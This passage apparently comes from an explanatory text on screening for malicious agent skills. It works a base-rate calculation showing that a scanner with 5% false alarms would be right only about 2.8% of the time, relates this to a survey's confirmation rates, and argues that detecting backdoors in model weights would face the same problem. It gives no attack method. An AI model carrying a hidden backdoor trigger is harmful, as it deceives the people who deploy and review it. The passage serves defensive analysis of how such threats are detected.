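\frac{0.90 \times 157}{0.90 \times 157 + 0.05 \times 98{,}223} \approx \frac{141}{141 + 4{,}911} \approx 2.8\%.
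$$

Reviewers would face about 35 false alarms for each malicious skill they found. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.14% and still catch 90% of the malicious skills.

The scanner is invented, but the survey had a similar result. The researchers eventually confirmed as malicious 3.7% of the skills flagged in the first screening, and 21% of the flagged skills that then behaved suspiciously in a container. The true shares may be higher, since some dormant skills probably escaped confirmation. A quick first scan followed by slower checks was still a sensible design, because it spared the reviewers from checking more than 99% of the collection.

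Nobody can do this calculation for model weights, because the share of released models with a malicious backdoor is unknown. If it is as low as the share of malicious skills, most alarms from a similar scanner would be false there too. Each alarm would also take more work to resolve, because a reviewer can read a flagged skill but would have to search a flagged model for a trigger that may not exist.
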